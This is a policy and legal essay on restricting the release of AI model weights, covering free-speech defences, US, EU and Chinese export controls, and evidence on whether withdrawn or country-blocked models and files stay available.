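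A licence that depended on a model's values would be much harder to defend. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating what developers write in the documents that set out those values would raise First Amendment problems.

If weights aren't speech, the Constitution requires none of these safeguards. A licence to release a model would then resemble the certificate an aircraft maker needs, which Mark and Scher suggest as a template for AI.

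Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless. In the Pittsburgh team's case, Congress might publish the hacking score that triggers refusal of a license, give officials 30 days to decide, and let the team go straight to a judge, who would require the government to prove the danger. The law would then have a reasonable chance of surviving whether or not the courts ruled that the First Amendment covers weights.

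These protections have drawbacks. Thirty days may be too short to test an unfamiliar model, and if officials must approve any model they can't prove dangerous in time, they will sometimes approve one they later want to recall. Even with the protections, a court applying strict scrutiny could still find that the law restricts too much. But Congress would take a bigger risk by omitting them, since a court might strike down the whole scheme after officials had come to rely on it.

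Current practice differs considerably from what Vagle recommends. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) described the Trump administration's review framework in October as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published it, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Because the framework is formally voluntary, a developer might struggle to show that the government had forbidden anything. If officials made it compulsory for open releases without publishing the criteria, a court that treated weights as speech could easily reject it on that ground.

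### Free expression law outside the United States

The First Amendment restrains only federal, state and local governments in the United States. It doesn't stop Meta from refusing Europeans a licence or Hugging Face from removing a file on its own initiative, and it gives a developer in Shenzhen no defence against the Chinese government.

In Europe the main guarantee is Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict that freedom if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as national security, and is necessary in a democratic society. European judges tend to focus less on whether something counts as expression than on whether the restriction is proportionate. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that two men convicted over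 their part in running The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, had exercised their freedom of expression, but it rejected their complaint because Sweden had sufficient reasons to punish them for helping others infringe copyright.

If the Pittsburgh team worked in Stockholm, a court would probably accept fairly quickly that posting the weights counted as imparting information. It would then ask how dangerous the model was, how severe the penalty was, and whether Sweden could have limited the file to verified researchers instead of banning its release.

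China's constitution also promises freedom of speech, but Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating it. According to Paradis, Chinese rules require AI systems to follow "socialist core values", and officials review training data and models' answers. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to publish weights against the government's wishes would have to persuade officials, because it could not ask a judge to overrule them.

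## Does export law still reach a model once it is published?

A developer needs a free speech defence only if some law forbids the release. American export law does not forbid the release of most files, because its rules do not cover software and technology that anyone can download and pass on. The European Union has a similar exclusion, and China proposed one in October 2026. The three differ more in how they treat a file before publication, when the developer still holds the only copy.

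A company that keeps its model on its own servers gets no such exclusion, so the US Commerce Department could at least try, in June 2026, to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. American export law therefore restricts developers who keep control of their models more than those who publish them.

### The published exclusion applied to weights

The exclusion for published material, in 15 CFR 734.7, applies in the same way to "software" and "technology", so it matters little to a developer who publishes weights which of the two they are. Under the EAR, software means programs, and technology means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Weights contain no instructions, so they fit better under technology, where Commerce put them the one time it listed them.

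Suppose a startup in Denver posts a model's weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, a short open-source licence. To fall outside the EAR, the weights must be unclassified, available to the public and free of restrictions on further dissemination. The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a private company's weights are usually unclassified. Anyone can download these weights, and the MIT licence lets them copy and share the file. The startup needs no export licence and, unlike publishers of non-standard encryption code, doesn't have to notify anyone.

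If the startup's licence copied Moonshot's special term for large hosts, the exclusion would probably apply, because everyone could still pass the file on. A licence that banned giving the file to people in named countries would be much harder to reconcile with the exclusion.

Until the startup posts the weights, they remain subject to the EAR. If it emails them to a business partner in Toronto a month before launch, it has exported an unpublished file, and whether it needed a licence depends on how Commerce classifies the weights. Researchers have more freedom to share work before its public release. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 734.7*, material also counts as published when an author submits it to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers, intending it to become public if they accept it. The examples include computer-readable datasets, algorithms and "some other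 representation of knowledge". A university could argue that weights are covered, though they are an odd fit for a rule about manuscripts and presentations.

Commerce does not seem to read its rule as requiring a licence for every first posting, although a strict official could argue that the upload itself exports a file that is still unpublished. If every first posting already required a licence, Commerce would have had much less need for a special rule on posted gun files.

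The exclusion also covers only the published file. Commerce separately restricts Americans' support for foreign military intelligence services, even when that support involves nothing subject to the EAR. An engineer in Denver who adapted the startup's published model for China's military intelligence could need a licence for her work, although anyone in Beijing could lawfully download the model. If a company retrains the published model and keeps the new weights private, those weights remain subject to the EAR.

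### How Commerce could keep published weights under control

The exclusion for published material is a regulation, so the Commerce Department can amend it. The department has already made exceptions for some encryption software and for printable-gun files, and it could add one for model weights.

To control the export of certain published weights, the United States would need both an entry on its control list that required a licence to export them and an exception that kept them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) after publication. Without the exception, a developer could escape the licence requirement by posting the file. The exception alone would keep the weights subject to the EAR, but exporters could still send them to most countries without a licence, as they can with most unlisted goods.

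Commerce could do this quickly, because Congress has exempted export control rules from the usual requirement to invite public comment and from much of ordinary judicial review. A developer could still bring a constitutional challenge, and would have good grounds, because Commerce would again be requiring a licence to publish. As with the gun files, the outcome might depend on whether the court thought the First Amendment covered the file at all.

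An exception for weights would affect Chinese models as well as American ones. The EAR apply to everything located in the United States, wherever it was made. If Hugging Face kept a copy of Kimi K3 on an American server, downloading it to Brazil would export it from the United States. Commerce would generally still have no jurisdiction over Moonshot's own copy in China.

Commerce would also have to decide what to do about models that were already public. If it treated them as it treats old gun files, an American might need a licence to repost a model that had been on foreign mirrors for years. Exempting them would avoid that but would give developers a reason to publish before the rule took effect.

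### Control number 4E091

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department added model weights to its export control list. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited exports of advanced chips.

A common estimate is that training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text:

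operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

By this estimate, a model with one trillion weights that uses all of them for every token reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. But many large models use only a small share of their weights for each token, and only that share counts in the calculation. A model that uses 50 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold, even if it has two trillion weights in total. Download size is a poor guide to whether a model would have fallen under 4E091.

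Commerce left open weights out of the entry. It also left out closed models less powerful than the strongest open one, since there was little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone could download. On its face, this meant a foreign laboratory could free some American models from control by publishing a more powerful one. Developers would have needed a licence to send the remaining closed weights to much of the world.

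Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded from then on. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says that Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office, which is nearly four months too early. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says more cautiously that the administration has a policy of not enforcing the rule. An agency can stop enforcing a rule well before it formally deletes the text. Either way, Commerce does not require developers to get licences under 4E091 for any weights, open or closed.

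### The June 2026 order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

When officials decided in June 2026 that two of Anthropic's models were too dangerous for foreigners to use, the export control list had no working entry for AI models. The Commerce Department instead used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a single company to get a licence for a particular export without first publishing a rule. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and switched off both models for everyone within hours.

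Commerce relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce used these powers to impose the same licence requirement on every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that nobody had used them this way before.

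According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find.

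The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, chosen "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

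Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. Commerce dropped the licence requirement a week later. Its lawyers could then argue that the case was moot, as they had done successfully against Daniel Bernstein after the encryption rules changed.

### Is access to a model an export?

Suppose one of Legion's employees in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract. Her question travels to a data centre and an answer comes back, but the model's weights stay on the server. Commerce had to treat this exchange as an export of the model, or at least a release of it to a foreigner.

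But in earlier advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau, BIS, told companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown found the opinions still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and cloud companies have relied on them for years.

For foreign users inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the deemed export rule, which requires a release. The Harvard Law Review essay cites BIS's 2016 explanation that neither briefly seeing an item nor having potential access to it is necessarily a release. A Fable user never sees the weights or the code, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic releases the model's technology when the model answers a question.

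The government could reply that people with access to a model can take the technology indirectly through distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison applies less well to users abroad, since sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export, but Anthropic was not sending them any of the model's code.

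The government has a stronger argument if it focuses on the models' answers. Rozenshtein argues that the EAR define technology broadly enough to include information necessary to develop or use controlled hacking tools. If Fable told a user in Moscow how to build one, Anthropic would have released that information to the user, wherever the weights were. This would justify controlling some answers. To justify cutting off every foreigner, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, which the two sides disputed. Commerce's letter did not support this argument, because it named the two models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

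In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that current law doesn't cover such use. That is a reasonable inference, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about what the law already covers. On the arguments so far, Commerce probably lacked the power to treat all access as an export, but it could defend a narrower order aimed at particular answers.

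The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic might have been able to rely on the published exclusion because Fable was widely available, but this seems doubtful. The exclusion covers subscriptions open to anyone only if subscribers obtain the published information itself. Fable's subscribers received the model's answers but could not obtain its weights.

Like Commerce, the Treasury could try to restrict published models, using the sanctions it runs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act bars the President from restricting "informational materials", a limit that Congress did not put in the export control statute. Someone who published weights could argue that the weights are informational, much as a university might argue that they are a representation of knowledge. That argument would be easier to make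 for a public file than for a paid service.

The doubts about access would not help a company that wanted to send its weights to a foreign customer. Rozenshtein considers weights "the cleanest fit" for export control, because whoever receives them has the technology itself. Commerce could therefore send an "is informed" letter to a developer about to release an open model. It would have to do so before the release, because such letters can cover only items subject to the EAR. If the developer posted the weights anyway, it could argue that publication had taken them outside the rules, while prosecutors could argue that it had exported the file when it was still unpublished and needed a licence. Given the prison terms involved, few general counsel would advise a company to test which argument a court would accept.

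### The European exclusion for the public domain

A 2021 EU regulation controls exports of dual-use items, which are goods and software with both civilian and military uses, through a common list. Notes to the list exclude software and technology "in the public domain", which means available without restrictions on further dissemination. In copyright law, the public domain contains only works that nobody owns, but under the EU definition a file can qualify even if copyright restrictions apply to it. A French developer can therefore keep any copyright in its weights and license them to the public without losing the exclusion.

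That addition might also help a developer whose licence excludes certain countries. The developer could argue that the exclusion only limits its copyright permission and so does not count as a restriction on dissemination. A regulator would probably answer that a clause forbidding people to pass a file to Brazil restricts dissemination, whatever its legal form. The American definition does not mention copyright in this way, so a developer there would have a weaker argument.

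The 2025 EU list had no entry written for model weights, so most European developers would not need the public-domain exclusion. But governments can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it may serve certain military purposes. The exclusion is set out in notes to the list, so it is less clear that it would protect a developer from that requirement.

European law is also stricter than American law about a first publication. Making listed software available online to people outside the EU counts as an export, and the public-domain exclusion covers only what is already public. The closest precedent is from 2012, when the Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, to obtain an export licence before publishing a paper on how bird flu could spread between mammals. He got the licence but challenged the requirement. A Dutch court ruled against him in 2013, holding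 that neither the public-domain exclusion nor the one for basic research applied. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving open whether the exclusions apply.

If the EU did list powerful weights, a laboratory in Paris could face the same demand before releasing a model. Once it had published the weights, with or without a licence, other people could rely on the exclusion to pass them on. The laboratory might still face punishment for an unlicensed release.

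### China's proposal of October 2026

China's draft list of new export controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published the draft with the science ministry on October 16, 2026, and took comments until November 15. It lists 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The ministry would prohibit exports of some, such as AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and require a licence for the rest.

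The thresholds for restricted models appear in 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine. A large model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least two trillion weights;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The computing threshold for training is the one Commerce used for 4E091, but the other two conditions cover models that the American rule might not have. Kimi K3 is restricted because of its size, regardless of how much computing its training took. Under the ranking condition, a model could come under the rules or fall outside them as its ranking changed, even if the model itself stayed the same, and much would depend on whose ranking officials used.

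Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion weights. Under the draft, the published versions of Kimi and Qwen would be exempt, but ERNIE would not be because it is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion weights but ranks in the top ten. It would also be exempt, because its developer has posted the full weights under the MIT licence.

In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Baidu would be exporting ERNIE 5.0 if it installed the model on a Singaporean bank's own servers, but not if the bank used ERNIE through an application programming interface, a website or an app. The ministry would thus take much the same position as BIS's old advisory opinions, which the US Commerce Department abandoned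 in its letter to Anthropic.

The draft does cover a first open release, however. The ministry counts open-sourcing a restricted technology as an export. It would grant an automatic licence, so in most cases developers could release as soon as they had filed. An American developer who posts weights under the MIT licence does not have to file anything.

An automatic licence is a light burden, but it would give Beijing notice of each release and an established point at which to stop one. Officials could withdraw the automatic treatment from the strongest models without changing the rest of the system. In July, Chinese authorities discussed a similar step with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The automatic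 licence is also unlikely to help with technology on the prohibited list, which, according to 荣, includes large models trained on what the government calls China's "core data".

Since October 16, a temporary rule has required Chinese exporters to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The rule applies until the final list takes effect. The ministry does not mention open-source releases in the rule. A developer who lets anyone in the world use its weights is arguably licensing them abroad, but exporters must enter the recipient, destination and expected price on the registration form, which suits a sale to one customer but makes little sense for a public download.

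Officials seem to have had company sales in mind. In 2025 Manus, a startup that had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and by August Manus was independent again. 荣 sees the case as an important reason for the new controls. The case also suggests why Beijing might treat published weights leniently, since Chinese companies can use a published model too, whereas a foreign buyer can take a private one away.

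### The regimes compared

The American entries in the table describe the rules without any new exception for weights. The Chinese entry describes the October draft.

| Regime | What is controlled | What publication changes | What remains controllable before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules in general | Sending software or technology abroad, and releasing technology or source code to foreigners in the US | Takes most unclassified files outside the rules, except some encryption software and gun files | Private transfers of weights, if Commerce requires a licence for them |
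| US control number 4E091 (January 2025, since withdrawn) | Weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Open weights were exempt | Transfers of closed weights to much of the world, had the rule remained |
| US order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 12–30, 2026) | Any foreign person's access to the two hosted models | Nothing, because Anthropic never published the weights | Transfers of the weights; Commerce's power over access is in dispute |
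| EU dual-use rules | Listed software and technology, with no entry written for weights in the 2025 list | Takes a file outside the list's controls, even if it is under copyright | Possibly the first posting of a listed file, as in the Dutch virus case |
| China's draft of October 2026 | Moving restricted models abroad, including onto foreign customers' servers | Takes technology that is already public outside the controls | Closed models, and the first open release, which needs an automatic licence |

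## What restrictions do to copies and to use

Even a restriction that survives every legal challenge may achieve little. Its effect depends on availability, meaning whether someone who wants the file can still find a copy, and on use, meaning how many people run it. Availability can fall without use falling too, because people who saved a banned file may keep running it after it vanishes from every public site.

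The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, confirms that nobody can recall published weights, but a government can't infer from this how many people will look for the remaining copies. Most of the evidence also comes from files that became famous because they spread despite restrictions. When a publisher takes down an obscure file and nobody reposts it, there is no lawsuit and probably no news story. The historical record may therefore understate how often removal works.

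### Files that stayed available

Nobody seems to have counted the copies of PGP outside the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an argument against relying on restrictions, treats the encryption controls of the 1990s as a failure because code is easy to copy. The court cases confirm that foreigners could get strong encryption software, but not how many did, and most people in the 1990s kept sending unencrypted email.

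For DeCSS, the DVD association counted 118 web pages, and Eric Corley listed nearly five hundred links. These counts come from opposing sides and measure different things, so they don't give a growth rate. Some of the people who posted copies were probably protesting the court orders. Neither count measures how many people used DeCSS to unlock a disc.

The design for the Liberator, Defense Distributed's printable pistol, spread faster. People downloaded it about 100,000 times within days of its release in May 2013, according to a Forbes figure repeated in WILL's *Downloads for 3D-Printed Liberator Gun Reach 100,000*. Most downloads came from the United States, followed by Spain, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to BBC reporting cited in Trusted Reviews' *3D-printed gun hits 100,000 downloads*, so people in at least five countries had the file by the time the company obeyed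 the State Department and removed it. Cody Wilson said that removing it from public access altogether might be "an impossible standard", Smithsonian Magazine reported. A file-sharing site already had a copy, and its operators refused to delete it.

No comparable count exists for the period after the removal. Blackman and Flores, the company's lawyers, told the Supreme Court that "millions of downloads" followed the company's publications in 2012–2013 and 2018, but they were counting its gun files in general. *Free For All! Liberator 3D Printable Gun Files Are Currently Being Downloaded*, a trade news story, describes a single later re-post. The hosting site removed the files after about 90 minutes, after more than 115 people had downloaded them.

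That is about 77 downloads an hour, compared with roughly 2,100 an hour if the first 100,000 took two days. The difference doesn't measure the ban's effect, because the re-post was on another site and came after initial interest had faded. The episode does show that a cooperative host can end a re-post early. None of these figures measures how many people printed a gun, which also takes a printer, materials and time.

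In 2023, a single leak defeated Meta's attempt to limit the weights of LLaMA, its first family of large language models, to recipients it had chosen. Meta offered them that February to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

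No reliable count of the leaked copies exists, but *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of who downloads and adapts open language models, describes Meta's first two Llama generations and Mistral's early models as the main platforms for open development through most of 2023. Meta released the second generation openly that July, so the leak explains only part of Llama's role. It is also unclear how many companies avoided the first generation because its licence banned commercial use.

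In August 2024 the company Runway removed an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Other people uploaded the model again.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download records up to August 2025 to rank models uploaded during the previous year by their share of downloads. Two re-uploads of the withdrawn model, version 1.5, took 2.4% and 1.1%. Their combined 3.5% was more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded single model on the list.

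Runway's withdrawal therefore did little to stop people getting the model. But no law had banned the re-uploads, and much other software already relied on this version. A withdrawn model might be harder to get if nobody depended on it, or if people could go to prison for posting it.

### Files that mostly did not reappear

A less famous case points the other way. In 2025 a model-sharing platform banned models made to imitate real people, which many people used to make sexual deepfakes. Before the ban, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had found more than 34,000 models labelled as celebrity imitations on the platform, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. After the ban, people moved roughly 5,000 deepfake models to another host, according to investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

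If the two counts covered the same kinds of model, only about 15% reappeared there. The counts come from different dates, may not use the same definitions, and exclude copies that people kept or shared privately. Still, they suggest that most of the models did not reappear in the most obvious place, though that is little help to the women whose likenesses are in the 5,000.

Popularity probably explains much of the difference between these models and Stable Diffusion. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. When a developer withdraws one of those 249, many people have a copy and a reason to restore it, but hardly anyone would notice if most of the others were withdrawn.

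### How few people it takes to restore a file

A simple estimate shows why the number of holders matters so much. Suppose a developer withdraws a model, *n* people still have the file, and each of them has a chance *p* of posting it again. Nobody posts it only if every holder refrains, so:

chance of at least one new copy = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 1,000 holders has a 0.1% chance of re-posting the file, the chance that none of them does is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one new copy is about 63%. With 5,000 holders, it is over 99%. The table also shows the chances if a legal threat makes each holder ten times less likely to post.

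| People who have the file | Each has a 0.1% chance of posting it | Each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A threat that makes people ten times more cautious could therefore make a difference to a model with 1,000 holders but almost none to one with 30,000. Popular models can easily have more than 30,000 holders. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Many of those are repeat or automatic downloads, but if only one in a hundred left a lasting copy with a new person, one month would add 30,000 holders.

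The estimate assumes that holders act independently, which they often don't. Suppose there is an even chance that a new law frightens everyone into keeping the file to themselves, and that otherwise each holder has a 0.2% chance of posting it. Each holder's average chance of posting is still 0.1%. But with 5,000 holders, the chance of a new copy is only about 50%, because half the time nobody posts the file. An order can also make people more likely to post a file, as it may have done with DeCSS, when posting became a form of protest.

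Some holders are also much more likely than others to post anything. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that a search of Hugging Face found 3,471 models with their built-in safety limits removed and 8,164 repackaged copies of them, about 2.4 per model. Three accounts had posted 52% of the copies. One of them, with 936 copies, had disappeared from the platform by the time the paper was published.

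The researchers argue that repackaging keeps these models available after the original is removed. That is plausible, but they counted copies without tracking what happened after a removal. Their figures also show that hundreds of copies can depend on one person, so a host that wanted to reduce the supply could start with a few accounts, though other people might take over the work.

People also may not be able to find or trust a new copy. The re-posted gun file lasted 90 minutes. Someone who downloads weights from a stranger can't easily tell whether the stranger has altered them, unless the original publisher left a digital fingerprint to compare them with. The formula gives the chance that a file comes back, not the number of people who will then use it.

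### Nobody has measured what a country exclusion does

No published study appears to measure how excluding a country affects a model's downloads or adoption. Meta's exclusion of the EU from Llama 3.2's image models is an obvious case to study, but there seem to be no published figures on how many Europeans got the models anyway or how many re-uploads appeared. The same is true of Tencent's territorial clause.

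Recent studies of Hugging Face come close to the question but don't answer it. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on the site, using 31 features that ranged from the length of the documentation to the size of the files. None of the features recorded whether a model excluded a country, and the researchers deliberately left out repositories with restricted access.

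Longpre and colleagues found that gated models, which make users accept conditions or share information about themselves before downloading, accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. That figure can't show whether gating deters people, because nobody knows how many downloads the same models would have had without it. Asking users for their names is also a much milder restriction than blocking downloads across a whole continent.

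Lambert and Brand sort downloads by the developer's region, not the downloader's. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, but that finding can't show whether people in an excluded country stopped downloading a model.

Hugging Face could probably run a better test, because it has the visitors' network addresses it needs to block them by country. It could compare European and American downloads of re-uploads of the blocked Llama models with downloads of similar models that Meta offered everywhere. If Europeans downloaded the re-uploads much more often than Americans did, the exclusion mostly changed where Europeans got the files, whereas if they downloaded other models instead, it changed which models they used.

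Even good download figures would not reliably show how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once and serve it to many customers, while automated tests download the same small model repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a popular program for running models, which downloads one old model every time its developers test their code. A restriction could reduce such downloads without affecting any users, or have no effect on a large deployment.

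The evidence is better on what happens to licence terms as people build on a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from models to the applications that use them, and found that developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of these steps. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar drift towards permissive terms when people adapt one model into another.

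Neither study examined country clauses separately. But if developers drop other restrictions this often, a clause excluding South Korea is unlikely to remain after many rounds of adaptation. A Korean programmer might then use the model without knowing that the original terms exclude her. Those terms may still bind her legally, but they can't discourage her from using it.

### Weak encryption that outlasted the export rules

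The encryption controls had a clearer effect on use than on copies. A foreigner who cared about privacy could find PGP, but most people abroad used the weak export editions of American browsers.

A browser and a website have to agree on an encryption method before they exchange anything secret. In the 1990s, an American website that wanted foreign customers had to accept the weak methods in those customers' browsers, so software makers put both strong and weak "export-grade" encryption into the programs that run websites. The US government relaxed its export rules in 2000, but much of this software kept the weak methods because removing them might break something and keeping them seemed harmless.

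In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a user and a website could trick them into using a 512-bit key, the longest once allowed for export, even when both supported strong encryption. By then anyone could break such a key within hours on rented computers for about $100. When the researchers first scanned websites with browser-trusted certificates, more than a third still accepted these keys.

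In May another team disclosed Logjam, a similar flaw in a different method of agreeing on encryption keys. It affected about 8% of the million most popular web domains. Many of those sites used the same standard number, so an attacker could do one long calculation in advance and then break each connection in about a minute.

These flaws are good evidence that the controls shaped mainstream products in America and abroad, and still did fifteen years after the government had largely abandoned them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* is right that the controls failed to contain the code. But if officials wanted ordinary foreign communications to be easier to read, they partly succeeded, and they made Americans less safe too.

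The scans counted websites that would accept weak encryption, so they don't show how many people had their messages read. There is also no good estimate of how many foreigners would have used strong encryption in the 1990s if their browsers had offered it. Even so, the episode shows the importance of defaults. A government that can influence what large companies build into their products may change what millions of people use, even if every enthusiast has a better version.

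### What blocking ChatGPT did

The most direct measurements of country limits in AI concern a hosted service, ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't offer it in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries, and early users needed a network address and a phone number from a permitted country. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) examines whether these limits kept scientists in the excluded countries from using ChatGPT.

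Researchers asked ChatGPT to polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. ChatGPT uses some words, such as "delve", unusually often, which made its edits easier to detect. The researchers applied the classifier to about 340,000 preprints, papers that scientists post before a journal has accepted them. By August 2023, about 12.6% of new preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the countries where OpenAI prohibited it.

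The gap appeared before the public in China could use a major Chinese chatbot, so a domestic substitute doesn't explain it. Greater demand might explain it, because scientists less comfortable in English have more reason to want help. The researchers therefore compared Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and again found more use in those under restrictions. They conclude that the block was ineffective in science, probably because so many people got around it, for instance with VPNs.

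That conclusion is convincing for scientists, but it may not hold for other people. More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, and they were written by educated people with a professional reason to take the trouble to get access. The study also can't show how much they would have used ChatGPT if it had been freely available, so the restrictions could have reduced use even if it remained high.

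Italy provides a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 over privacy concerns. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used more than 36,000 accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with others in Austria, France and Spain.

They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though routine tasks such as fixing bugs suffered slightly. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because they had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of the same ban, found an immediate 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity.

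The two studies measure output differently, so both results could be right. A sudden change in either direction suggests that the block interrupted some people's use, at least for a few days. Both studies found signs of growing interest in VPNs. But neither had data on who was using ChatGPT, and programmers kept access to other AI tools throughout. A short ban also shows little about how people would respond to one they expected to last for years.

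OpenAI could shut off a ChatGPT account it detected in a blocked country, but someone who downloads a model's weights has to get past a block only once. A country limit on weights should therefore be weaker against determined people than the limits on ChatGPT, which were already weak. The comparison is less certain for everyone else, because running a model takes more effort than opening a website.

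### Users who switch and users who stock up

People who can't easily get one model may choose another. DeepSeek's adoption is strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia (Euronews, 2026), and named restrictions on American services as one possible reason.

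If so, the restrictions changed what ordinary people used, even though many scientists got around them. They would have moved users from an American product to a Chinese one, which Washington probably wouldn't want. But the figures can't establish the cause, because DeepSeek is also cheap, and in Africa it benefits from promotion and from partnerships with companies such as Huawei.

Restrictions may also prompt people to copy more. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) examined forks, the copies of a code repository that programmers make to work on. Around major American policy events, mostly controls on chips, forks linked to China rose by 0.143 a week per repository, about one extra fork every seven weeks, while forks linked to the United States rose by 0.012 a week.

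The study reports an association, and other things were happening at the same time, including the rapid improvement of Chinese models. The controls in the study applied to chips rather than weights. But it makes sense that developers who fear losing access to foreign technology would turn to software they can keep.

Jin and colleagues also found that researchers at American companies discuss Chinese models in their papers, but American patents almost never mention them. Lawyers may be removing names they consider awkward. If a government restricted a model and references to it then disappeared from official documents, that wouldn't show whether companies had stopped using the model or only stopped mentioning it.

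*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on how countries might cope with losing access to American AI, advises keeping lawfully obtained weights instead of relying on a download site to stay open. It adds that the weights are useless as a fallback without enough computing power to run them. If a government announces a restriction months in advance, people have time to download the weights before it takes effect. More people will then hold copies, and somebody is more likely to re-post the file.
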